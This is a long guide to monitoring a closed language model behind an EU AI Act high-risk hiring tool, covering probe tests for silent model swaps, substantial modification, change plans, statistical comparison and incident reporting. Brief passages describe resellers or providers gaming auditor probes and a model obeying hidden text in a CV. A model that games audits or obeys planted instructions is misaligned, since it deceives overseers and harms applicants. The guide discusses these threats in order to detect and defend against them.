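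*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheap test for this case. When language models are asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour at random, they choose some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The customer asks five such questions 1,000 times each through the model company's own API and stores the results. To audit the reseller, the customer then asks it the same questions 50 times each. For every question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of frequencies and produces a p-value.

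The last step combines the five p-values in a way that lets one strong signal count:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the others give 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, *T* is about 63.5 and the combined p-value is 0.005. A plain average of the five p-values is 0.44, which would hide the signal.

The researchers tried the test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for every other in turn. For the four models they examined in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored reference cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

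The test also raised an alarm when the model was the right one but its settings differed from the reference. A neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature sometimes triggered it, and a large change of settings always did for GPT-6 Sol. A firm that buys GPT through Azure and uses OpenAI's own API as the reference may therefore get an alarm only because Microsoft adds its own filters. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model is genuine either, since a dishonest reseller could recognise the five questions and send only those to the genuine model.

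### What an alarm leaves open

When Chauvin and colleagues asked for log probabilities through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Those 164 included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which shut down in January 2027, so the firm has to check whether their successors also return log probabilities.

In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens on GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Paying for 16 tokens instead of one would raise the yearly cost of log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still trivial. A minimum of several hundred tokens would raise the cost significantly.

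*Silent Updates* (2026) notes that outsiders can't directly tell whether a closed API's model has changed or only the way the company runs it. The firm can ask the model provider, but the replies from Lambda and Nebius suggest that asking may not settle the question.

A method that can detect the loss of 0.1% of a model's weights will also detect many changes that no applicant would notice. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracy on programming tasks. Tests can also miss a change. The answers of Kaplan's reasoning model showed almost none of the shift until nine tenths of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off the same model shifted steadily. A firm that runs its probes without reasoning to save money is testing something slightly different from the tool it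 sells.

A fault that affects only a small share of requests can escape all of these tests. In the worst hour of the 2025 incident, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, so a round of 250 probes in that hour would have included about 40 misrouted requests. If the share had been 1%, the round would have included two or three, too few for any of the tests to detect the fault.

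**Recognisable probes.** A model provider could spot a customer that sends "x" every hour and treat those requests differently. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a company that tunes an updated model to give the old answers to the questions auditors usually ask. Large suppliers have little reason to do that to an ordinary customer, and being caught would harm them more than admitting to an update. The firm can make its probes harder to spot, at no cost, by using its own unpublished applications and sending them from the same account, at varying times, among real traffic. Only cryptographic evidence from the provider's own machines could prove that probes aren't treated differently.

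### Watching live results

Fixed probes can't reveal a problem that affects only the applications employers are sending this month, so the plan also has to cover real use. Ordinary technical monitoring can miss these problems too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that an API's error rate stays flat when a model's answers change in substance, because every request still succeeds. The firm needs to watch the distribution of answers: their length, the number of refusals and above all the scores.

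*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names the Population Stability Index as one of the standard tools for this. It divides results into bands and sums (*new share* − *old share*) × ln(*new share* / *old share*). The usual alarm level of 0.1 is a poor guide for the ranking tool:

| Score | Share at release | Share this week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 30% | 36% | 0.011 |
| 40–59 | 25% | 27% | 0.002 |
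| 60–79 | 30% | 26% | 0.006 |
| 80–100 | 15% | 11% | 0.012 |
| **Total** | | | **0.031** |

The share of applicants who reach the pass line of 60 has dropped from 45% to 37%, but the index is at less than a third of its alarm threshold. With 1,000 applications in each period, that drop is more than three times what chance would usually produce. The firm should therefore track the pass rate itself, separately for each employer and language.

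A falling pass rate may mean that the applicants have changed, for instance because students apply for shop jobs in June. If scores on the reference test set have moved too, the model or the software around it has changed. If they haven't, the cause is probably in the applications.

**Sampled human checks** are the only direct measure of whether the tool is still accurate. If two assessors review the same 100 randomly chosen applications each month, at six minutes per application, the work takes 20 hours in total. At 87% accuracy, the margin of error for one month is about 6.6 percentage points, so only a severe decline would be detectable. After six months and 600 applications, it is 2.7 points. If a second language model checks more applications, the firm should record which model it used in every run, as the monitoring system for search engines in *MOSS* (2026) does.

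**Feedback from deployers** arrives faster if it is easy to give. The chain has to report problems, but a recruiter with forty vacancies to fill won't write a letter about a strange ranking. The tool could put a "this ranking looks wrong" button beside each applicant. It could also count how often recruiters interview people from far down the list.

**Delayed labels** are outcomes that employers learn months later, such as whether a new shop assistant passed the trial period. They are valuable but badly skewed. If a chain hires 30 of 1,000 applicants, it doesn't learn how the other 970 would have done, including any qualified people the tool ranked too low. The tool already adds some random low-scoring applications to recruiters' lists, which helps fill this gap if the chain records what recruiters thought of them.

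### Logs, including those the firm doesn't hold

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and they must support monitoring by both the provider (under Article 72) and the deployer. Recording each call with its settings and model names covers much of this. The firm should also record every round of probes, with its date, the stored sample used for comparison, the p-value, and what somebody decided to do about each alarm. Without a record of those decisions, the firm will appear to an authority to have ignored the alarms.

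Article 19's six-month minimum for keeping these logs covers only those under the firm's control. Some of the most useful logs are outside its control, because only the model provider knows which server handled a request, which hidden instructions were in force and which version of the serving software ran. The model provider may keep these records only briefly, so the firm should send it the identification numbers of suspicious requests on the day of the alarm. The contract should also state how long the model provider keeps these records and whether it will share them.

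### A schedule for the ranking tool

Testing more often can reveal a change sooner, but it also produces more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats delay and false alarms as the two central quantities in monitoring. A test with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 88 false alarms a year if the firm runs it hourly, three or four if it runs it daily, and one every two years if it runs it weekly. With weekly testing, however, a change could go unnoticed for seven days.

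The firm can ask Miao's five questions each day and compare the answers with those it collected on release day. The test is designed to catch a swapped model, so it may miss subtler changes, but it works at the default temperature and without log probabilities.

| How often | What the firm does | When it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | Checks the model name and the format of the reply | The name is wrong, or more than 5% of replies in an hour are invalid |
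| Every day | Asks the five questions 50 times each; tracks log probabilities if the API returns them | A p-value below 0.01 on two days in a row |
| Every week | Scores the 1,000 reference applications again, and a control set with a second model | More than 28 applications change sides |
| Every month | Has assessors judge 100 random live applications; compares pass rates by employer and language | Accuracy over the last six months falls below 84%, or a pass rate moves and the applicants don't explain it |
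| Every quarter | Reviews recruiters' feedback and the outcomes of hires; adds new applications to the test set | Several employers report the same kind of error |

The requests cost very little, far less than the assessors' 240 hours a year. At the prices Miao and colleagues list for September 2026, the daily questions cost about $18 a year with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $13 with GPT-6 Sol. If an application and its prompt take 1,500 tokens, the weekly run costs about $160 a year with either model, or around $420 if the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time.

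If the daily questions raise an alarm, the firm should run the reference applications that same day before deciding whether to do a full retest. If fewer than 28 of them get a different outcome, it records the alarm, asks the model provider about it and does the weekly run twice a week for a month.

A full retest repeats the accuracy and robustness tests from before release, including the subgroups and the five runs. Any of these should trigger one:

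- The model provider announces a new version, or the name in the replies changes.
- More than 28 reference applications change sides, and a second run the next day confirms it.
- The monthly checks or the employers' reports point to a loss of accuracy, overall or for one group.
- The firm changes its own prompt, settings or software.
- Twelve months have passed since the last one.

The firm should always compare new results with the sample from the last full test as well as with last week's. If it replaced that reference sample after every harmless alarm, the model could drift a long way in steps too small to cross the limit.

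## Decide what a change requires

When a full retest confirms that the ranking tool's answers have changed, the firm has to decide whether the tool may go on ranking applicants and whether the law now treats it as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. A change that the firm planned for may not require a new assessment but may still leave the tool too inaccurate to use.

### What counts as a substantial modification

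Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system that meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system goes on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

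The definition sets no condition on who makes the change or whether anybody intended it. A change to the model is a change to the ranking tool, even though the model runs on another company's servers, because without the model the tool infers nothing and wouldn't be an AI system.

The word "affects" is vague. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page counts any change that "may affect" compliance. Its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, and replacing the model seems at least as drastic. But the article requires that compliance *is* affected, and a recital can help to interpret an article, though it can't override one. If accuracy falls from 87.0% to 86.8%, the tool meets every requirement as well as before. A sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when the evidence in the technical documentation no longer supports the declaration the firm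 signed.

Under Article 43(4), which the 2026 amendment left unchanged, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the firm sells no more copies and existing customers keep using the tool. For the ranking tool, this means going through internal control again and issuing a new declaration. According to Schnurr's summary of the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, providers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. A new model affects nearly all the accuracy and robustness tests, but probably not the design of the recruiter's screen.

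Classing a change as a substantial modification therefore adds little work for an integrator that assesses itself, since it has to retest anyway. The classification matters more to a provider that must pay a notified body, and to a firm that sold its tool before December 2027 and relies on the transitional exemption, which ends when the design changes significantly. A recital of the Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification, so switching to a new model could bring an exempt tool under the whole Act.

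### When the model's owner makes the change

Schnurr describes a vendor that sells a high-risk hiring tool to a retailer and later upgrades it by replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. The tool's accuracy changes significantly. In Schnurr's view, the vendor has made a substantial modification to its own system unless the initial assessment anticipated such an update or the Act's exception for learning systems applies.

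That vendor chose the new model, and the ranking tool's firm might find out afterwards. Customers could have found out this way in October 2026, when Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor. Under Article 25(1)(b), any "other third party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could make Google the provider of every hiring tool that called the old model, including tools it doesn't know about.

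That result would be hard to defend. The model company changed its own product, not the tool, and Article 25(4) treats it as a supplier that must provide information and help. Article 15 also requires the integrator to keep performance consistent throughout the tool's life, and that requirement would have little effect if a supplier's update could shift the duty to somebody else. But no authority has settled the point, and Schnurr raises the question of how model changes and downstream systems interact without resolving it. The firm should assume that it is responsible for every change in the model, whoever made it.

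It is less clear whether the firm can have "foreseen" a change that it didn't know about. The workable reading is that it can foresee a kind of change, such as new serving software, and write down the limits within which the tool must still perform. If the firm had to describe each change individually, it could never foresee a silent one, but if a sentence such as "the model may change at any time" were enough, the condition would exclude nothing. Schnurr reads the exception for learning systems in a similar way, since changes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could create new risks.

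| Change | Did the first assessment foresee it? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The firm moves to a successor that meets the limits in its file | Yes | Not substantial |
| The model provider alters its serving software, and results stay within the limits | Yes, if the file covers such changes | Not substantial |
| The model provider redirects the name to another model | Only as a kind of event | Substantial, unless a full retest shows that the limits hold |
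| The new model misses the limits | Not to that extent | Substantial if the firm keeps using it |
| The new model can process video, and the firm adds video interviews | No | Substantial |

*prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft of a quality management standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, requires providers to control planned changes and review unintended ones, because either can result in a substantial modification.

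### Tests from other product laws

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as still in preparation, and they don't appear to have come out by early December. Until they do, an integrator can use two related sources.

Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new if three things are true. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen. And somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. For the ranking tool, the hazard is that a recruiter never sees a qualified applicant. A new model that overlooks more qualified applicants raises the risk, even if it writes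 better explanations.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidance on that law assessed software updates by whether they open up new ways to attack the product, or alter how likely or serious a known risk is. The final guidance, announced on 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, also covers substantial modification. It isn't binding and concerns cybersecurity, so it doesn't set how much accuracy an integrator's system may lose. An integrator can still use its method. A new model may obey hidden text in a CV that the old one ignored, which would be a new way to attack the tool, so the firm has to repeat its manipulation tests as well.

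Schnurr wants the AI Act guidelines to include examples of changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on medical device software does. The guidelines would also sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. The scheme includes revised system prompts and reconfigured filters. A model provider can alter both behind an API, so the firm can't dismiss a change merely because the weights stayed the same.

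Schnurr also warns against reading the term so broadly that providers stop improving their systems for fear of new paperwork, and would normally leave routine updates outside it. But Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of minor changes has together become substantial, while acknowledging the extra burden. For a tool built on a closed model, the reassessment seems worth the burden. If the limit is 2 percentage points per model change, three successive models could each lose 1.9 points and take the tool from 87.0% to 81.3% without failing a comparison.

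### Write planned changes into the first assessment

Article 43(4) contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system or its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

A supplier's update doesn't fit this exception well. The recital explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but in an update the supplier's engineers replace one finished model with another, and the ranking tool itself learns nothing.

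The integrator may not need the exception for learning systems, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen and planned changes for every kind of system. Annex IV, point 2(f), likewise requires a description of pre-determined changes "where applicable", without mentioning learning. But the sentence on learning systems would be redundant if any provider could avoid a new assessment by planning its changes, so a court might infer that only learning systems get this benefit. It could also read the sentence as a clarification for the systems that change most. The reading that covers all systems seems better, and CEN-CENELEC's draft supports it by applying its clause on pre-determined changes to continuous learning "and other situations". An integrator that relies on this reading should record its reasoning.

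The draft suggests that the technical documentation describe each planned change and its expected effect on performance, how to tell versions apart, and a step-by-step procedure with data, test methods and numerical limits. It adds an assessment of the risks, including the cumulative effect of all planned changes. An entry for the ranking tool might read:

> We may replace the language model with a later version from the same supplier. The purpose, languages, hiring criteria and data sent for each applicant stay the same. We may adjust the prompt and move the pass line between 55 and 65, using only the tuning data. Before a switch, we run all reference applications five times and repeat the robustness tests. We switch only if the 95% interval for the change in accuracy from the version in our first assessment lies entirely above −2 points, and the new version meets the release limits for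 overall accuracy, recall and each named group. If the model changes without notice, the tool sends applications to recruiters unranked until the new version passes the same tests. We tell employers about every replacement and give them the new figures.

The firm should also be able to justify the 2-point tolerance. Recruiters' own accuracy was 84%, so a tool that fell from 87% to 85% would still be slightly more accurate than they were, but it would misjudge 20 more applicants in every 1,000 than before.

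A fixed pass line is a common weak point. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a declared change plan and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarms may then perform worse, although nobody changed them, because their thresholds assume the old risk scores. A better model that marks every CV five points lower would likewise push some good applicants below a pass line of 60.

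### What the FDA asks of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek advance authorisation for planned changes through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled device software two years later.

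A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. CEN-CENELEC's draft follows nearly the same outline, so an integrator can use the FDA's guidance as a worked example.

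An integrator should copy the limits in the FDA's approach. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer must be able to verify and validate them. A change outside the plan, or one that fails its protocol, normally can't rely on the authorisation.

Two differences weaken the comparison. First, the FDA examines a plan before the manufacturer uses it, whereas under internal control nobody outside the firm has to see the ranking tool's plan before the first sale. An overly generous tolerance might therefore be discovered only after it has harmed applicants. Second, the FDA's plans cover changes that a manufacturer tests before making them. The firm can do the same when it moves to a successor model, but when the model changes without notice, the test always comes too late for some applicants, so the sample entry has a separate rule for such changes.

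### Compare both versions on the same applications

Suppose the firm runs a successor model on the 1,000 reference applications and compares its answers with the old model's stored answers, using the median run for each.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 830 | 40 | 870 |
| **Old version wrong** | 25 | 105 | 130 |
| **Total** | 855 | 145 | 1,000 |

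Accuracy falls from 87.0% to 85.5%. McNemar's test uses only the 65 applications on which the versions differ, because the other 935 don't show which is better. If the versions were equally accurate, losses and gains would be about equal. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 ≈ 3.46

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. An exact version of the test gives about 0.08. Both are above the customary limit of 0.05, so a hasty report would conclude that there is "no significant difference" and approve the new model.

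That conclusion answers the wrong question. McNemar's test looks for proof that the versions differ, and a lack of proof counts in the new model's favour. The firm needs the reverse, evidence that the new model is *not much worse*. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The firm sets the largest loss it can accept, calculates a confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval stays on the right side of that limit:

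(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here this gives −1.5 ± 1.6 percentage points, or −3.1 to +0.1. That interval includes both a loss of about three points and no loss at all, so the test does not establish whether the new model stays within the 2-point tolerance. Under the plan, an unclear result counts as a failure.

The choice of test changes what a firm gains from testing less:

| Applications tested | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | McNemar p-value | 95% interval | 2-point tolerance shown? |
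|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 5 | −1.5 points | 0.41 | −5.0 to +2.0 | No |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | −1.5 points | 0.06 | −3.1 to +0.1 | No |
| 10,000 | 360 | 300 | −0.6 points | 0.02 | −1.1 to −0.1 | Yes |

With 200 applications, the difference is not statistically significant, but only because the sample is so small. With 10,000, the loss is statistically significant but small enough to accept. A firm that approved models on "no significant difference" would approve the model in the first case, where the sample is too small to measure the loss well, and reject it in the second, where the loss is acceptable.

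The overall figure isn't enough either. The firm's release limit required the lower end of the accuracy interval to reach 84%, but for 855 correct judgments it is 83.2%. Recall may have fallen further. Suppose 30 of the 40 lost cases were qualified applicants, and only 5 of the 25 gained ones were. The tool would then recognise 215 of the 300 qualified applicants instead of 240, cutting recall from 80.0% to 71.7%. That is far more than chance would explain, although overall accuracy barely changed.

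A larger test set makes a clear answer more likely. If a new model were exactly as accurate as the old one but differed from it on 6.5% of applications, it would meet the tolerance only about 70% of the time with 1,000 applications, and about 94% of the time with 2,000. The firm should therefore enlarge its reference set before the model provider announces a retirement.

After a failed test, the firm can label more applications, rewrite the prompt or try another model. Repeated attempts on the same applications make a lucky pass more likely. If ten prompts each had a 2.5% chance of passing wrongly, and their results were independent, there would be a 22% chance that at least one passed. The firm should therefore use fresh applications for the final test.

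### The quality management standard

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and maintaining their products. The standard for quality management systems, EN 18286:2026, is the first for the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

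With that citation, a firm that follows EN 18286 can rely on the presumption of conformity, mainly for Article 17's requirements. The firm still has to show that the ranking tool is accurate.

The October 2025 draft, which the standards bodies revised before publication, indicates what the procedures involve. For outside suppliers, the provider must:

- document criteria for choosing them, including their record of reliability and the likely effect of their product on the system
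- monitor and re-evaluate them
- decide which acceptance tests their products must pass, and keep the results
- ensure that supplied products and services stay within the control of its own quality management system

An integrator can't control how a model company maintains its servers, but it can control which answers it accepts. The weekly run of the reference applications serves as its acceptance test. For the supplier's record, the integrator can log every unannounced change, the notice it received for each retirement and how long each question went unanswered. If a supplier redirects a fixed model name without warning, the integrator should lower the supplier's rating and perhaps end the contract.

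The draft requires the provider to review both intended and unintended changes. If needed, the provider must then act on any loss of quality, any risk it hadn't accepted at the last conformity assessment and any gap in its monitoring. The technical documentation must reflect all versions of the product. If the ranking tool uses three models in three years, the file needs three sets of results, each linked to the employers who received that version.

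Under the European Union's amended text, the quality management system must be proportionate to the provider's size, and small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may simplify certain elements of it. The Commission still has to develop guidelines on which elements these are. It must also adopt guidance and a template for the post-market monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the ranking tool's duties begin.

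### From the alarm to the authority

When a second run confirms an alarm, the firm should first preserve the evidence by freezing its prompt, settings and software and saving the model's replies and request numbers. This is partly a legal precaution, because after a serious incident Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

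The tool then switches to its fallback, either unranked applications or a backup model that has already passed the same tests. If the replies carry the wrong model name, the firm should switch without waiting for the second run. The firm starts the full retest and asks the model provider what happened only after the switch.

Somebody also has to deal with the applicants whom the changed model has already scored. Suppose the tool processes 2,000 applications between two weekly checks and the model changed right after the earlier one. If 6.5% of outcomes changed, as in the comparison above, about 130 applicants ended up on the other side of the pass line. The firm can't tell which ones if the old version is gone. It can use its logs to list every low-scoring application from that period and ask employers to read them again:

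> On 12 March we switched off ranking because the language model behind the tool had changed. Between 5 and 12 March, the tool may have given some qualified applicants low scores. Please reread the applications on the attached list before you reject anyone. We will write again when ranking resumes.

Three legal thresholds determine whom else the firm must inform:

| What the firm knows | What it must do | Whom it must inform | When |
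|---|---|---|---|
| It has reason to think that the tool doesn't comply (Article 20) | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | Immediately |
| The tool also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 20) | Investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem | The market surveillance authority, which polices products after sale | Immediately |
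| The tool has caused a serious incident, or probably has (Article 73) | Report and investigate it | The authority of the country where it happened | Immediately, and within 15 days of learning of it at the latest |

The deadline falls to ten days after a death, and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A fall in accuracy from 87.0% to 85.5% isn't a serious incident. But serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination against disabled job applicants. If the new model marked down everyone with a sign-language certificate, the firm would probably have to report it. If employers in several countries used the tool, this could be a widespread infringement, which has the two-day deadline. CEN-CENELEC's draft mentions that deadline only for critical infrastructure. The firm can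 send an incomplete first report and add the details later.

An integrator reports to a national authority. Since the 2026 amendment, a company that built both the tool and the model would usually report to the AI Office instead.

The firm can correct the problem by going back to an earlier version, if the model provider still offers it, or by moving to another model that passes. If nothing passes, the firm has to withdraw the ranking function, but it can keep selling the rest of the product, such as the searchable list of applications. The file should record the alarm, the test results, the model provider's answer, the firm's decision and its reasons for treating the change as substantial or not. If the model provider doesn't answer, that is not a reason to close the case, because the firm's duties depend on how the tool performs, not on who caused the problem.

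### When the model provider retires the version

Retirement is a change that the firm can see coming. Its first assessment can foresee that a successor will replace the model, but not how good that successor will be, since it may not exist yet. The same limits therefore apply as for any other planned change. With 60 days' notice, the firm might proceed as follows:

| Days before shutdown | What the firm does |
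|---|---|
| 60 to 55 | Runs the successor and one model from another supplier on all accuracy and robustness tests |
| 55 to 40 | If neither passes, revises the prompt on the tuning data, while assessors start labelling fresh applications |
| 40 to 25 | Finishes the labelling and runs the final test |
| 25 to 14 | Updates the technical documentation, completes a new conformity assessment if necessary and sends employers the new figures |
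| 14 to 0 | Moves to the new version and compares it with the old one on live applications |

Labelling 1,000 fresh applications takes two assessors 100 hours each, or two and a half working weeks, which uses up much of the notice period. A firm that waits a month before its first test will probably miss the date. The firm reduces the rush by adding new applications to its reference set every quarter.

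The best available successor may be the one with 85.5% accuracy. It fails the criteria for the planned change, but the firm can't stay at 87.0% because the old version is about to disappear. The firm could then treat the switch as a substantial modification, carry out a new conformity assessment and declare the lower figure. The successor would still have to meet the limits for recall and for each group, and the lower end of its accuracy interval would have to reach 84%. At 85.5% accuracy, that requires testing on about 2,300 applications instead of 1,000.

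If the successor doesn't meet those limits either, recruiters will have to receive applications unranked from the day the old model shuts down. The firm should offer this unranked mode from the start and describe it in its contracts with employers, because a retail chain with 4,000 applications for Christmas jobs will need more staff to read them.

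## Get stronger evidence or different access

All the tests so far use what the firm can see through its API account, but the Act lets two outside bodies ask for more. A notified body, the independent assessor that biometric systems and some regulated products need, can ask for the trained model. A market surveillance authority can ask for data sets and source code. An integrator that builds on a closed model can hand over only part of this material.

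### When an assessor asks for the model

Under *Annex VII*, as published on the European Commission's site, the notified body first examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, the training, validation and testing data. It can require more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It may make a reasoned request for access to the model, including the relevant parameters, only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The European Parliament and Council did not change this annex in the 2026 amendment, and their new version of Article 43(3) keeps model access as a last resort for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

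Annex VII states that the notified body "shall also be granted access" to the model, but doesn't say who must grant it. The integrator can't, and the annex places no duty on the model provider. This matters only if the tests don't convince the notified body, in which case the integrator will probably get no certificate. Failing on training data would be worse, because the annex requires the integrator to retrain the system before applying again. With a closed model, that means switching to another one.

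For systems certified under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, including one that the provider merely "becomes aware of". The provider must therefore report a confirmed silent change, and the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. Under internal control, the firm with the ranking tool assesses the change itself.

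The annex does not require the access to pass through the integrator. The model provider could agree to let the notified body examine the model on the model provider's own machines. An integrator whose product needs outside assessment should get that agreement before building on the model, because it will have little bargaining power once the product is finished.

### When an authority investigates

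An authority may examine the ranking tool, although no notified body does. *Article 74*, which the amendment also left unchanged, requires the provider to give the authority full access to its documentation and the data sets used to develop the system, as far as the authority needs them. The firm can supply its reference test set, tuning data and the assessors' labels.

The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The firm can hand over its own software and prompt. Unlike Annex VII, the paragraph on source code doesn't mention models or parameters, so it is a doubtful basis for demanding weights from anyone.

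The authority can also ask the AI Office for information about the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. It can send a reasoned request if it has made all appropriate efforts and still can't finish its investigation. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, and the authority must keep this information confidential.

The amended Article 77 also lets bodies that enforce non-discrimination law, such as equality bodies, obtain the file through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider where necessary. These bodies may therefore see the subgroup results for older applicants, and they are the most likely to question them.

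A firm doesn't breach Article 74 just because it has no model weights to hand over, but it still has to provide good evidence that its tool is accurate and robust. The AI Office usually supervises a company that builds both the model and the tool, and can order it to give access to the system and explain how it works.

### Five ways to close part of the gap

| Option | What the firm gains | Main cost | What it still lacks |
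|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated deployment of the closed model | Separate capacity and, if the contract says so, fixed weights and software | Capacity that stands idle most of the time | A way to check the promise |
| Testing access under a confidentiality agreement | Causes of errors, and the model provider's own results | Lawyers and specialists | Knowledge of later versions |
| Check by a trusted third party or regulator | A verified statement about material that the firm may not see | Low per customer if many share one report | A legal right to it |
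| Proof of which model answered | Evidence that the weights haven't changed | From a few per cent of speed to minutes of computing per answer | Any evidence of quality |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | A version that nobody else can change or retire | Hardware, staff and perhaps accuracy | The training data, and a limit on worst-case behaviour |

**A dedicated deployment** reserves machines for one customer, which removes interference from other customers' traffic. OpenAI has sometimes kept a retired model running for customers who bought such capacity. But the provider can still install new software on reserved machines, so the contract must name the weights, numerical precision, serving software, hidden instructions and filters, and forbid changes to any of them without notice. The firm should keep running its daily probes, because it is still relying on the provider's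 promise.

The cost depends on how much of the capacity the firm uses. Suppose the ranking tool handles 2,000 applications a week at 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 4 million tokens. A machine that processes 1,000 tokens per second would finish in 67 minutes and stand idle for the rest of the week. At the API prices used earlier, the same work costs about $840 a year. Dedicated capacity makes more sense for a company that processes applications for thousands of employers.

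The firm can ask in its contract for **testing access under a confidentiality agreement**. This might let it see evaluation results by language, run CVs with the filters off, or have a specialist look for traces of an applicant's age in the model's internal computations. Such access is most useful when the firm has a specific suspicion. If German CVs score five points lower than their English translations, a week of access might show whether a hidden instruction is responsible. The results cover only one version of the model on one date. The agreement must also let the firm show them to authorities and notified bodies, or the firm can't use them as evidence.

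**A trusted third party** could check material too sensitive for the model provider to give to every customer. Schnurr suggests this for internal procedures, data sourcing and security weaknesses, with a private verifier where the companies don't consider a regulator the right body to hold competitors' secrets. One examination could serve thousands of integrators, so this would be the cheapest of these options for each of them.

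Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this approach. It obliges suppliers to help the provider of the high-risk system, so a model company that reports to a regulator instead has not clearly met its duty. A private verifier fits the Act better because the integrator still receives the result through a contract. The authority's existing route through the AI Office doesn't fill the gap because it opens only after an investigation has stalled, when the tool is already in use.

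Until a standard scheme exists, the firm could ask for a signed report that lists the model version, the date, the tests, the documents the verifier saw, and who paid for the work. A specific finding such as "The verifier confirmed that no weights changed between 1 March and 31 August" would add to the file on Article 15, but a general assurance such as "An independent expert reviewed our safety processes" would add nothing.

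### Proof of which model answered

Statistical probes can suggest that a model has changed. A stronger method would require the model provider to prove that the agreed model produced a given answer.

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) describes a way to keep a compact record of a model's computation by compressing the largest values in its last internal layer into a short code. A checker who has the same weights runs the text through the model again and compares the codes. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The code takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For a model with 4,096 two-byte values per token, storing all of the layer's values would take about 262,000 bytes, roughly a thousand times more.

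TOPLOC requires the checker to have the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use it directly, but a verifier that holds the weights in confidence could. The method also suits a firm that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a model provider show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to those weights. With each answer, it can then supply a proof that the committed weights produced that output from that input. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took seconds.

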